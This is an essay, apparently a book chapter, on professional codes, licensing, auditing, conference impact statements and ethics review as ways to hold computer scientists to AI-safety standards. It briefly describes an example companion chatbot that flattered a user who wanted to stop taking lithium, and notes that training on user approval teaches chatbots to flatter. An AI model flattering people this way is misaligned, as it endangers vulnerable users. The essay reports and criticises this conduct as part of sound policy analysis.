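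## Is computing a profession that can hold its members to a standard?

Doctors disagree about many treatments, but the medical profession can still hold them to a standard. Doctors who fall far enough below it may lose the right to practise, even if they disagree with the rule they broke. Computer scientists might also be able to hold one another to a standard on AI safety without first agreeing how dangerous AI is. That depends on whether computing is a profession in the way medicine is.

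Sociologists have long argued about what makes an occupation a profession, but four features come up repeatedly. Members go through long, specialised training. They accept a duty to the public that can override what a client or employer wants. The profession controls who may enter, usually with the state's backing. It can also discipline its members and, as a last resort, expel them.

Medicine has all four. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors and can strike people off it. In 2010 it struck off Andrew Wakefield over how he had conducted research supposedly linking a vaccine to autism.

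Civil engineering has a looser form of licensing. Texas began to license engineers in 1937, shortly after a gas explosion at a school in the town of New London killed about 300 people. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. But many American engineers have no licence, because most states exempt people who work for manufacturers and don't offer their services to the public.

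Computing has professional training and written duties to the public, but anyone may write software for a living without completing the training, and the professional societies can discipline only the people who choose to join them. If computer scientists made a bargain with the public, as the social contract argument supposes, the profession has few ways to make them keep their side.

### What the ACM asks of computing professionals

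The ACM adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. The latest version makes the public good "the paramount consideration" when the code's principles conflict (ACM, 2018), so an engineer may have to break a promise of confidentiality to her employer. Some people who commented on a draft thought the term "public good" was too vague to mean anything. According to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, the drafters replied that a code for readers all over the world needed a broad term, and that people share a rough sense of good and evil. That shared sense is enough to judge software that cheats its customers, but it helps much less when the public is divided, for instance over whether a company should release a powerful AI model.

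The code is more specific about risk. Computing professionals should evaluate the systems they work on, including the possible dangers, and take "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess those risks frequently while the system is in use, or not deploy it.

Taken literally, this rule is strict. Developers often learn what a general AI model can do only by testing it, so the rule covers practically every such model. A company could not release a chatbot and then move its whole safety team to the next one. The rule is also hard to follow for a developer that publishes a model's weights, since it can't then see how most people use the model or recall it if a reassessment goes badly.

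The drafters had not planned to say much about AI. Communications of the ACM reported on an earlier draft that some members wanted explicit principles for AI. The drafters answered that the general principles already covered particular technologies, and that supporting materials were easier to change than the code. They seem to have been largely right, because the rule on unpredictable systems still applies to systems that hardly anyone expected in 2018.

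Computing professionals also have a duty to report any sign that a system might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to "blow the whistle", but they should first assess the situation carefully because a mistaken report can also cause harm. They may disclose confidential information that shows a breach of the law or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. The law may or may not protect them when they do so.

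Suppose the engineer behind the companion app that agreed with a man who wanted to stop taking lithium is an ACM member. Under the ACM's code, she should have analysed what might happen if she rewarded long conversations. Once she learns of the fault, she has to report it, and if her manager ignores her, she may have to go further. She can cite the code to her manager, but it gives him no reason to listen unless he cares about his own standing with the ACM.

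Most of these duties are stated with "should". The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times because, as Communications of the ACM explained, someone who "must" follow two conflicting principles would break the code whatever she did. The final version softened the draft's statement that computing professionals "must always support the public good", but it added a "must" for reporting any issue that might lead to major risk.

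The code goes further in one respect than Dietterich and Horvitz, who called for safety practices only if a significant risk was proven. When a system becomes part of society's infrastructure and no proper standards of care exist, the code gives computing professionals a duty to make sure that someone develops them.

### What happens when somebody complains

The ACM's ethics committee handles complaints against members. Under the procedure in force in 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days to report a suspected breach. The committee's chair decided whether to pursue it, and the chief executive could appoint people to interview those involved and look at documents. The chair could then recommend a penalty, ranging from a letter of admonishment, through a ban from conferences or ACM publications, to suspension or expulsion. This was an improvement on the 1992 code, whose only sanction was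 expulsion.

A member who rejected the penalty could get a hearing before the ACM's governing council, or sometimes before three of its members. The full council had to find it more likely than not that the breach occurred, and three quarters of all its members had to agree. The president decided appeals, but the ACM has since given that task to a separate committee.

The procedure is fair to the accused, but the ACM rarely needs it. A 2023 article in Communications of the ACM reported five to ten complaints a year under the code, of which two to five were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The society had more than 100,000 members in 2026, according to ACM's *Excellence and Impact Recognized by World's Preeminent Computing Society* (2026). If membership was similar a few years earlier, the ACM received at most one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. The General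 Medical Council, which oversees a few hundred thousand doctors, receives thousands of complaints a year.

It is more likely that people harmed by software don't know who wrote it, or whether the author belongs to the ACM, than that ACM members behave very well. The ethics committee's chair and the ACM's chief executive could also decline any complaint, for example because another organisation had a greater interest in it or a court was already dealing with it. Those grounds would probably cover the most serious cases, such as a death that led to a lawsuit against an AI company.

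The ACM is busier policing its journals. It receives about 100 complaints a year about publications, according to the same article, and could act on about 35 of them. Being barred from ACM journals or conferences may seriously damage an academic's career, while an engineer at a company that publishes nothing would lose only her membership. So the ACM has more power over researchers than over the people who decide how a product works.

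Secrecy weakens the sanctions further. The ACM tries to keep its disciplinary proceedings confidential, although it may announce the result to members. In 2023 it consulted members on a draft policy of disclosing more about serious cases, sometimes to the offender's employer. A law firm warned that the risk of a defamation claim would be "significant". Medical regulators can publish their decisions because the law gives them that job. A voluntary society has to worry about being sued, so it is likely to punish members privately, which teaches other members very little.

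### The AAAI's code

AAAI, which Dietterich led when he wrote the 2015 column, adopted the ACM's code in January 2019. It replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional" almost everywhere and kept most of the rest, including the rule about systems with unpredictable risks. Members who break the code may face suspension or expulsion. AAAI lists no revision since then, so its code predates ChatGPT by nearly four years.

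Other professional bodies have been updating their codes of conduct. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, citing the rise of AI as one of the challenges behind the change (ICE, 2026). The Australian Computer Society, which lets anyone complain about a member, was reviewing its code that spring, according to its *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints*.

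Civil engineers have revised their code because of AI. An engineer who uses a chatbot to check a bridge faces a new practical question about what she may sign, which a rule can settle. AI researchers have not revised their code in response to AI. It already has demanding rules about risk, but it doesn't explain how often to reassess a model or what finding should lead a developer to withdraw it. The ACM's policy committees published principles on generative AI in 2023, which members can consult, but a member who ignored them would not necessarily break the code.

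### Does reading the code change what developers decide?

A code could still work without many complaints if people followed it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this in the United States on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

The participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas in random order and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted online, about matters such as collecting users'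 data or being honest with a customer. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test.

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the page with the code did not change the result. In a university press release (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill asked what the profession could do instead to promote ethical behaviour.

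The experiment's small size weakens it as evidence against codes. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, compared with 59% of the others. A gap of 12 points could easily arise by chance in groups of about 50. With groups of that size, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 27 points or more, and the threshold was higher still once the researchers rightly corrected for testing 11 dilemmas. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this study would probably have missed that effect.

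The comparison group had also just heard that their company cared about ethics. The experiment therefore shows that the ACM's text added little to a general reminder, not that it had no effect. Participants reported what they would do, with no job or bonus at stake. A single questionnaire also could not test how a code affects people over several years when teachers explain it, colleagues expect them to follow it and someone enforces it. McNamara and colleagues mention earlier studies in other fields. Several found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others found no effect.

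Two minor results may matter more than the main one. Only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, and about half were not familiar with the ACM. It is hard to imagine half of a country's doctors being unfamiliar with its main medical association. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Those 19 may already have been more interested in ethics, but people may plausibly remember a scandal better than a list of principles.

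### Why software engineers have no licence

Licensing would bind people who ignore codes of ethics. In June 1998 Texas became the first American state to recognise software engineering as a licensed branch of engineering. No suitable examination existed, so the state licensed experienced applicants without one.

The ACM was then working with the IEEE Computer Society, part of the main professional society for electrical engineers, to turn software engineering into a recognised profession. The two had agreed on a separate code of ethics for software engineers, and *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* announced it in Communications of the ACM. But in May 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers because it thought licensing was premature and would do little to make software more reliable. In 2000 the ACM also withdrew from the joint effort to define what a software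 engineer should know, because it thought the effort had become too closely tied to licensing.

The ACM had good reasons to oppose licensing in 1999. The public takes a licence to mean that its holder knows how to do the job safely, and experts did not then agree on how to produce reliably safe software. Licensed engineers in America also had to pass a general examination that covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers need. Licensing might have kept out good programmers and reassured the public without justification.

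David Parnas, who had resigned from the missile defence panel in 1985, took the other side. He was a licensed engineer in Ontario and thought people who did engineering with software should meet the same kind of requirements as other engineers. Bridge builders had licences long before they had computers to model a bridge. A licence can keep out people who don't know the basics, though it doesn't guarantee that its holder's work is sound.

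The IEEE Computer Society and others helped prepare a national examination, which opened in April 2013. Five years later, when the United States had well over a million software developers, the council that ran the exam announced that only 81 people had taken it and that it would close after April 2019.

The examination may have been good, but few people took it because hardly anyone needed it. Most developers work for companies, and no law required their employers to have a licensed engineer approve the software. A voluntary licence takes time and money to get and doesn't stop an unlicensed rival from doing the same job. In Canada, where provinces restrict the title "engineer", technology companies complained that the rule made recruiting harder, and Alberta exempted software engineers from it in 2023.

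The ACM's objection is even stronger for AI. Many of the experts in Field's survey did not know basic terms from AI safety, so the people who would have to write an exam on the subject are unlikely to agree on a syllabus. Much of what candidates learned in 2019 would also be of little use for testing a model today.

A licence certifies knowledge, but it can also give an employee the power to refuse. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve every companion app, the engineer in the example could withhold her signature, and her manager could not release the app without finding another licensed engineer willing to risk their career by approving it. That protection would be worth having even if the licensing examination were mediocre. It would work less well for a large AI model, because hundreds of people contribute to one and nobody understands all of it, so the person who signed might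 be taking responsibility for something she had no way to check.

### Is AI too different from medicine?

By 2019 companies, governments and researchers had published dozens of statements of AI principles. Many resembled those of medical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's choices. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that year in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* that AI development lacked four things that make such principles work in medicine: a common aim and a duty to put particular people first, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

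Doctors and patients broadly share the goal of improving the patient's health, and the law in many countries requires doctors to look after their patients' interests. An AI developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of its users. Companion apps are a clear example, because the company profits from conversations that may be bad for the user.

Doctors have conflicts of interest too. Some earn more if they operate more, and others work for drug companies. Civil engineering may be a better comparison, since an engineer working for a developer who wants a cheap building still owes a duty to the strangers who will use it. So a profession does not need patients to hold its members to a standard. But civil engineers can rely on building codes and courts for support when they refuse a client's request.

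Mittelstadt argues that doctors have debated their duties for centuries and can draw on earlier cases, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. This is true, but people can easily overestimate the age of medical ethics. Doctors routinely withheld diagnoses from patients well into the twentieth century, and the modern rules on research with human subjects date mostly from after the Second World War. Computer scientists have also debated their duties since Wiener's time. A tradition can develop in a few decades, though with AI the profession may not have that long.

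The lack of methods is easiest to see with fairness. A lender that uses AI to predict defaults may want the predictions to be equally reliable for every group, so that the same share of the people flagged in each group would default. It may also want to turn away the same share of those who would have repaid in each group, and to approve the same share of those who will default. Researchers have proved that no realistic system can meet all three aims if the groups default at different rates. A principle that requires fairness doesn't specify which aim the lender should give up. Medicine has ethics committees and many precedents for choices like this.

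Developers have more tools now than when Mittelstadt wrote. They publish descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, and they pay people to attack models before release. But few of these methods have a record of preventing harm, so he could still fairly call them unproven.

The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, treat software as a product. People injured by defective software can therefore sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. This partly answers Mittelstadt's objection about accountability, but it makes companies accountable and changes little for individual developers.

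Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, gave a more general reply in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that nobody can derive design rules from broad principles, but argued that principles are useful mainly for changing the field's culture, by making it normal to ask certain questions. This claim is hard to test. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues doesn't refute it, because a questionnaire is too brief to show a change in culture. But if principles work mainly through culture, they will do little about a company that doesn't share it.

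Mittelstadt also wanted to keep principles. His proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk AI. He found it strange that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. His argument therefore supports making AI development more like a profession, rather than relying on codes alone.

### Standards for systems, and a register for auditors

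Another approach is to leave developers unlicensed and check their work. Engineers have long done this with technical standards, and since 2020 the IEEE has published a series of standards on the ethics of computer systems.

*IEEE 7000*, from 2021, describes a process for designing a system. The team identifies the people who will use the system and others it may affect, asks them what they value, ranks the answers and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. Psychiatric patients, for example, might have told the makers of the companion app that they sometimes need to hear that they are wrong. *IEEE 7001*, from the same year, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, so that a buyer can ask for a level and a tester can check it. Another standard covers failsafe design, which Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for.

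These standards supply some of the methods that Mittelstadt found missing. But they are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and a team can follow a process faithfully and still build something harmful. Someone also has to check whether the team followed it.

Illinois will require independent AI audits from 2028, and California passed a law in 2026 providing for a register of AI auditors. A draft bill in Congress would have a federal agency license auditors. These measures start with the people who inspect AI and do not require those who build it to hold a licence.

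New York City tried a version of this earlier, with poor results. Since July 2023, employers there have had to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools to choose staff, and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision. But employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, which makes the audit requirement weak.

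It also matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, with industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. AI models are harder to measure than smokestack emissions, but an auditor hired by an AI company would be just as tempted to please the client.

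A register of auditors can help with this if it does more than show the public who is in the business. If the state also sets an entry test, bars auditors from taking other work from the companies they inspect, and strikes off those who write false reports, it has created most of a profession. Financial auditing developed roughly this way. American states license accountants, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, despite auditors having approved its accounts, Congress set up a board to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies.

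AI auditors don't yet have agreed training, and they would face the same shortage of settled knowledge that led the ACM to oppose licences for software engineers. Their task is somewhat easier, though, because they have to find out whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run and whether its system passes some of their own, rather than know how to make an AI system safe in every situation.

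These laws are therefore more likely to produce a profession of AI auditors than one of AI developers. That would still give some computer scientists a formal role in setting and enforcing standards, with public authority that the ACM and the AAAI have never had. It would also affect developers indirectly, since people who expect an inspection tend to keep records and run the tests the inspector will ask about. A competent auditor would probably notice that the companion app agrees with patients who want to stop their medication, and the company would have to fix it. But the engineer who chose the training signal would not need a licence to make the same choice in her next job.

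## Have research institutions made researchers answer for the effects of their work?

Computer scientists have no licence to lose, but their field can still impose duties on them through funding, publication and teaching. Funders can refuse a grant or ask for changes while a project is only a plan. Conference reviewers can reject a paper, but they usually see the project when it is finished. Universities decide what students must learn to earn a degree, which reaches nearly everyone in the field, but teachers cannot control what their students do later.

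Computer scientists have argued most about publication. They publish mainly at conferences, and a few papers at a leading one can decide who gets a job, so authors will usually meet a conference's demands in some form.

### The proposal of 2018

In March 2018 a group from the Future of Computing Academy, which the ACM had set up for people early in their careers, posted a proposal online that was later reissued as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). The group compared their field to a medical profession that writes about the benefits of treatments but not the side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to discuss the work's possible harms as well as its benefits, with evidence for both. For example, someone who invents a device that lets disabled people manage a task alone would have to mention that helpers may lose their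 jobs and that some users will miss the company.

Reviewers would need to know which harms an author could reasonably be expected to discuss. The group suggested starting with relevant harms that had received significant media coverage. This is fair to authors but works badly for new dangers. A researcher who trained chatbots on users' approval would not have had to discuss flattery until newspapers had reported on it, and by then the apps would be on sale.

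Hecht and colleagues thought that conferences should not reject papers for seeming likely to do more harm than good, but that universities should count a habit of harmful research against people who apply for jobs or tenure, much as they count plagiarism. They were stricter about grants, since taxpayers have no reason to pay for research that will hurt them. The proposal on jobs and tenure would have done the most to make researchers answer for the effects of their work, rather than only describe them, but universities don't seem to have adopted it.

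One objection is that nobody can predict how others will use a general method. The group replied that authors already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on drivers' jobs, were obvious years ahead. This reply only works against authors who promise benefits but leave out the risks, and it doesn't show that computer scientists are good at this kind of prediction. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) mention a critic's worry that the predictions would be closer to "speculative fiction". They also point out that the people a technology is likely to affect may notice problems its inventors miss.

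### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include an impact statement on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. The instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply to them.

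Nanayakkara and colleagues read statements from the accepted papers in random order until new ones added little, stopping after 300. They sorted passages into themes and counted how many statements touched on each. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and work or employment in 6%. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, at 30%, and authors often treated it as a benefit without explaining who would gain.

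The statements differed most in how specific they were. One paper warned that "unemployment may increase due to the increased automation enabled by the deep learning", which would be equally true of hundreds of other papers. Another presented an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers (CHWs). The paper pointed out that the algorithm could handle thousands of cases at once, which might encourage health services to switch to automated calls and texts, "potentially displacing CHW jobs". A health service could act on this second warning, for example by promising to keep the home visits, whereas the first is too general to be much use to anyone.

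Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 statements, mostly by counting. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, with rates from 25% for theory papers to 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals may mean it as a benefit without using a positive word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read the statements closely, also found authors who left out negative effects or flatly denied that there were any.

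These figures partly support the complaint that impact statements are box-ticking. In a separate survey of about 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS, the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. But 16% had sought outside help, and three quarters of the theorists wrote something although the organisers had told them they needn't. The test was also partly unfair, because the conference announced the rule when many projects were nearly finished, so most authors could only describe what they had already done. Neither study could show whether anybody chose a different project afterwards.

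The longest and most thorough statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model from which the company later developed ChatGPT. It covered misuse, bias and energy consumption, and the paper won one of the conference's awards. But OpenAI had put the paper online in May 2020 and begun offering access to the model in June, six months before the conference. Reviewers could have asked for a better description of the risks, but they had no say over the model's release.

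### From statements to checklists

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covered many aspects of responsible research, including whether others could reproduce the results and whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now had to fit within the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page for it and the other new requirements, but authors could use the whole page for another experiment.

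NeurIPS still required the checklist in 2025 and rejected papers without review if they lacked it. It asked authors whether they had discussed the positive and negative effects of their work, and whether they had put safeguards on any model or dataset with a high risk of misuse. Authors had to justify their answers briefly, but answering "no" was not generally a reason for rejection.

By contrast, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made impact statements compulsory in 2024. But if a paper has only the usual consequences of advancing machine learning, authors can use a ready-made statement, which says that the paper may have many consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to write boilerplate and thought that even this would be better than silence, but they probably didn't expect a conference to supply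 it. The ready-made statement saves time for a theorist who has nothing to add, but the researcher with the flattering chatbot, who does have effects to discuss, can use it just as easily.

Many critics of AI publish at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). In 2024 its organisers encouraged authors, but did not require them, to add an "adverse impact statement", because research on ethics can do harm too (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2024, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*). For example, an audit that explains how to fool a fraud detector is useful to fraudsters.

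Security researchers have adopted the strictest of these rules. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2025 requirements of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Every submission needed a section on ethics. Authors who failed to address the possible harm from doing or publishing the work risked rejection, however good the science was. Those who found a flaw in a product normally had to tell its maker immediately. Another security conference advised giving makers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication.

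Such a rule is easier to write for security than for AI in general. A web browser has a known maker, who can repair a flaw, and known users, who are in danger until that happens. When someone finds a better way to train language models, there is no single maker to warn and no repair to wait for. Security researchers could also draw on decades of arguments about disclosure. But some AI research closely resembles theirs. Someone who discovers a phrase that bypasses chatbots' safety training can tell the companies before publishing, and a conference could require this.

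Most of these conferences also have some form of ethics review. At NeurIPS, an ordinary reviewer can flag a paper for people with expertise in ethics to examine. In the first year, the organisers reported rejecting four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The review may still have worked, because ethics reviewers can also ask for changes, and authors who expect a review may avoid the worst mistakes. Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate committee, smaller and drawn from more disciplines than the main one, and want conferences to publish how many papers it reviews and the results. Publishing these figures regularly would make it much easier to judge whether the reviews do any good.

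### Researchers inside companies

Conference rules assume that authors can find out how people will use their work and do something about it. A researcher at a technology company may be unable to do either. In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 companies, and 16 said they began to think about the impact statement only when the deadline was close.

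Many researchers believed that their research affected society only when it went into a product. They often didn't know whether that would happen, because product teams kept their plans secret even from colleagues. So they left the risks to the product teams, which was another case of the problem of many hands, this time inside a single company. But the product teams were in a hurry. One researcher studied the limitations of a model that describes images for blind people, but by the time the paper came out, the product team had already built the model into new features to meet a quarterly target. A junior researcher who worried about how people might misuse face-swapping software, especially users under 18, kept quiet to avoid being a "buzz killer".

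All but two of the 25 researchers confused harm to society with the ordinary ethics of doing research, even though the sample included specialists in responsible AI. When Deng and colleagues asked one of them about the effects of the team's work on society, the researcher talked about protecting the privacy of study participants. A better form could clear up that confusion, though it could not give researchers the right to see the product team's plans. Deng and colleagues designed one with help from the researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment, then tried it with 15 interns. Users work through the people a project may affect and the ways it may go wrong, and they can return to the form as the project changes.

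Companies often release the most capable models without peer review. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published its own technical report, which left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. The report did describe risks, and several companies now publish similar documents with their models, some of them much longer and better informed than any conference statement. But no outside reviewer can send these documents back. Hecht and colleagues foresaw that some research would bypass reviewers and suggested that technology journalists ask the same questions. Journalists can embarrass a company that won't answer, but they can't delay its product. Cranor and colleagues admit that oversight of online archives, where researchers post papers before review, is still a "work in progress".

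### Withholding the grant

Many universities have boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, that review research on people to protect the participants. Under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so a project that trains a model on existing data may never come before them, even if the model could harm people outside the laboratory.

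Stanford University tried to fill this gap in 2020 with its Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Researchers applying for a grant from the university's AI institute must submit a statement of their project's main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain what principles people in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own project's design follows them. Stanford added the second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

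The institute first uses scientific merit to choose the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a panel then read each one, usually one from a nearby field and one from a more distant one. The panel has included philosophers, historians, sociologists, doctors and computer scientists. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and meet to discuss the hardest cases. Some researchers get only comments, while others have to reply and may have to revise their plans more than once. The institute pays out the money after this process ends. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

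In its first year the review covered 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. The panel asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Its most useful intervention may have been on a plan for AI tutors. The panel noticed that a system trained to keep students enrolled as long as possible might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project and to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

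The review of a project on detecting stress at work had a less convincing result. The researchers had warned that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use the technology to watch people, but they had offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would reduce those risks, and the researchers eventually promised to explain the design's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. Such explanations are unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor workers' stress, and a stricter panel might have asked whether the project should go ahead.

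Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and heard from 23 projects. All who replied were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the second figure is very uncertain. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*, the programme's web page, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. The survey also had no comparison group and no measure of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. People who have just received a grant may be inclined to speak well of the process that led to it. The survey does show that researchers will put up with a review of this kind, which had been far from certain.

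The university's page still reports the first-year evaluation, but the review has continued since then. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of requiring it for the AI institute's grants. A more convincing test would compare similar projects with and without the review and check, some years later, how people had used the projects' results.

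The review's main advantage over an impact statement is that it happens before the research begins. If the researcher behind the flattering chatbot had applied to a fund like this one, a psychiatrist on the panel might have asked how the method would affect someone with delusions, and the researcher could have built a test for that effect before training anything. The panel also answers much of the objection that computer scientists are not qualified to predict social effects, because they no longer have to do it alone.

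But like the 1976 rules for genetic engineering, the review covers only people who need the money, and a company that pays for its own research has no reason to apply. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before giving their researchers something they want, such as permission to hire. Access to public computing power could be a similar incentive at universities. Deng and colleagues report that in January 2023 a US government task force recommended requiring applicants for a planned national AI computing resource to consider their projects' effects on society. An academic who can't afford to train a large model would have a strong reason to comply.

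### Ethics in the computer science course

Universities have long taught the ethics of computing in separate courses, which students can easily treat as something to get out of the way. In 2017 Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist who had served on the AAAI's 2008–2009 panel, and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS at Harvard, which brings ethics into ordinary computer science courses. Philosophers work with the teachers and take over part of each course, often a single class, to discuss an ethical problem that the technical material raises. A machine learning course might discuss discrimination, for instance. Students who take several courses return to ethics in each one and learn to see it as part of the technical work.

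Other universities have copied the idea, and some have tried to measure its effects. Researchers at the University of Toronto surveyed students and reported that classes like these made them more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with ethical questions. These results are encouraging, but they measure students' views of themselves soon after a class, and a student who feels able to deal with an ethical problem may still miss one at work. The experiment in which the ACM's code made no measurable difference to developers' choices at least tested decisions. A comparable test of teaching would give graduates a realistic design task a few years later, without mentioning ethics, and record who noticed the ethical problem in it.

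National and international guidelines have changed too. In early 2024 the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI endorsed the 2023 curriculum recommendations, which give ethics more time than before but still only a small part of the required core. The recommendations also make AI a much larger part of that core, which gives teachers more chances to discuss its risks alongside its methods. But each department decides how far to follow them.

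Some teachers want to go further and teach ethics, security and effects on society in every year of the degree. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), NUS and Google's report on two workshops in Singapore, describes this proposal. The organisers admit that nobody has yet tested their proposals. They also worry that students who let AI write their programs get less practice in thinking problems through. That matters for safety too, because graduates need to understand what a program does before they can warn anyone about it.

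Even excellent teaching would work slowly. Someone who started a degree in 2024 may not have much say over a product until the 2030s, and most people who design today's models finished their education before such teaching began. They may also have learned more from colleagues than from lecturers. The junior researcher with doubts about face-swapping software recognised the danger without any help, but didn't have a manager who wanted to hear about it.

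### How much research goes into safety?

Hecht and colleagues hoped their rule would encourage more research on reducing harm. If funders, conferences and teachers had greatly changed researchers' priorities, some of the change should be visible in what researchers study.

The usual estimate is that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. It comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, which used software to classify scientific articles and found roughly 30,000 on AI safety between 2017 and 2022. The number grew quickly over those years, but so did the rest of the field. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and more than 20 others put the share at 1–3% in the journal *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

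The 2% figure is only a rough guide. It covers the years before ChatGPT had much effect on research, so the share may have risen since. It also counts articles, while the proposal in *Science* was about money. One expensive experiment at a company may matter more than a hundred short papers. Companies don't publish everything they learn about the safety of their models, and few outsiders know how much they spend on safety research.

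It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the technique of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want. The same technique made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and it can teach them to flatter. A classifier given only a paper's abstract has to label work like this as safety research or not, and a funder that promised a third of its budget to safety would have to make the same choice.

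## What have public warnings by computer scientists achieved?

Funders, conferences and teachers can influence researchers, but not governments or the public. Computer scientists who want to reach those two groups have mostly written open letters, a great many of them since 2015. A letter takes little effort, since one person drafts a page and colleagues add their names. Newspapers then report the famous signatories. A letter might draw attention to a danger, bring money to research on it, or lead to a binding rule. It is hard to tell which of these a letter has done, because people tend to write one when many others are already worried. The best evidence is a visible link to the letter, such as a donor who pays for what the signatories wanted or a politician who cites them.

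### Research priorities and principles

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and then published a letter on research priorities. The signatories asked for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", and an attached document suggested topics from software verification to the labour market. Thousands of people signed, including Dietterich, Horvitz, Hawking and Musk. Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it divided about $7 million among 37 projects, one of them Dietterich's. No later letter is so clearly connected to funding. But Musk had been at the meeting in Puerto Rico, so he might have paid for the research even without the letter.

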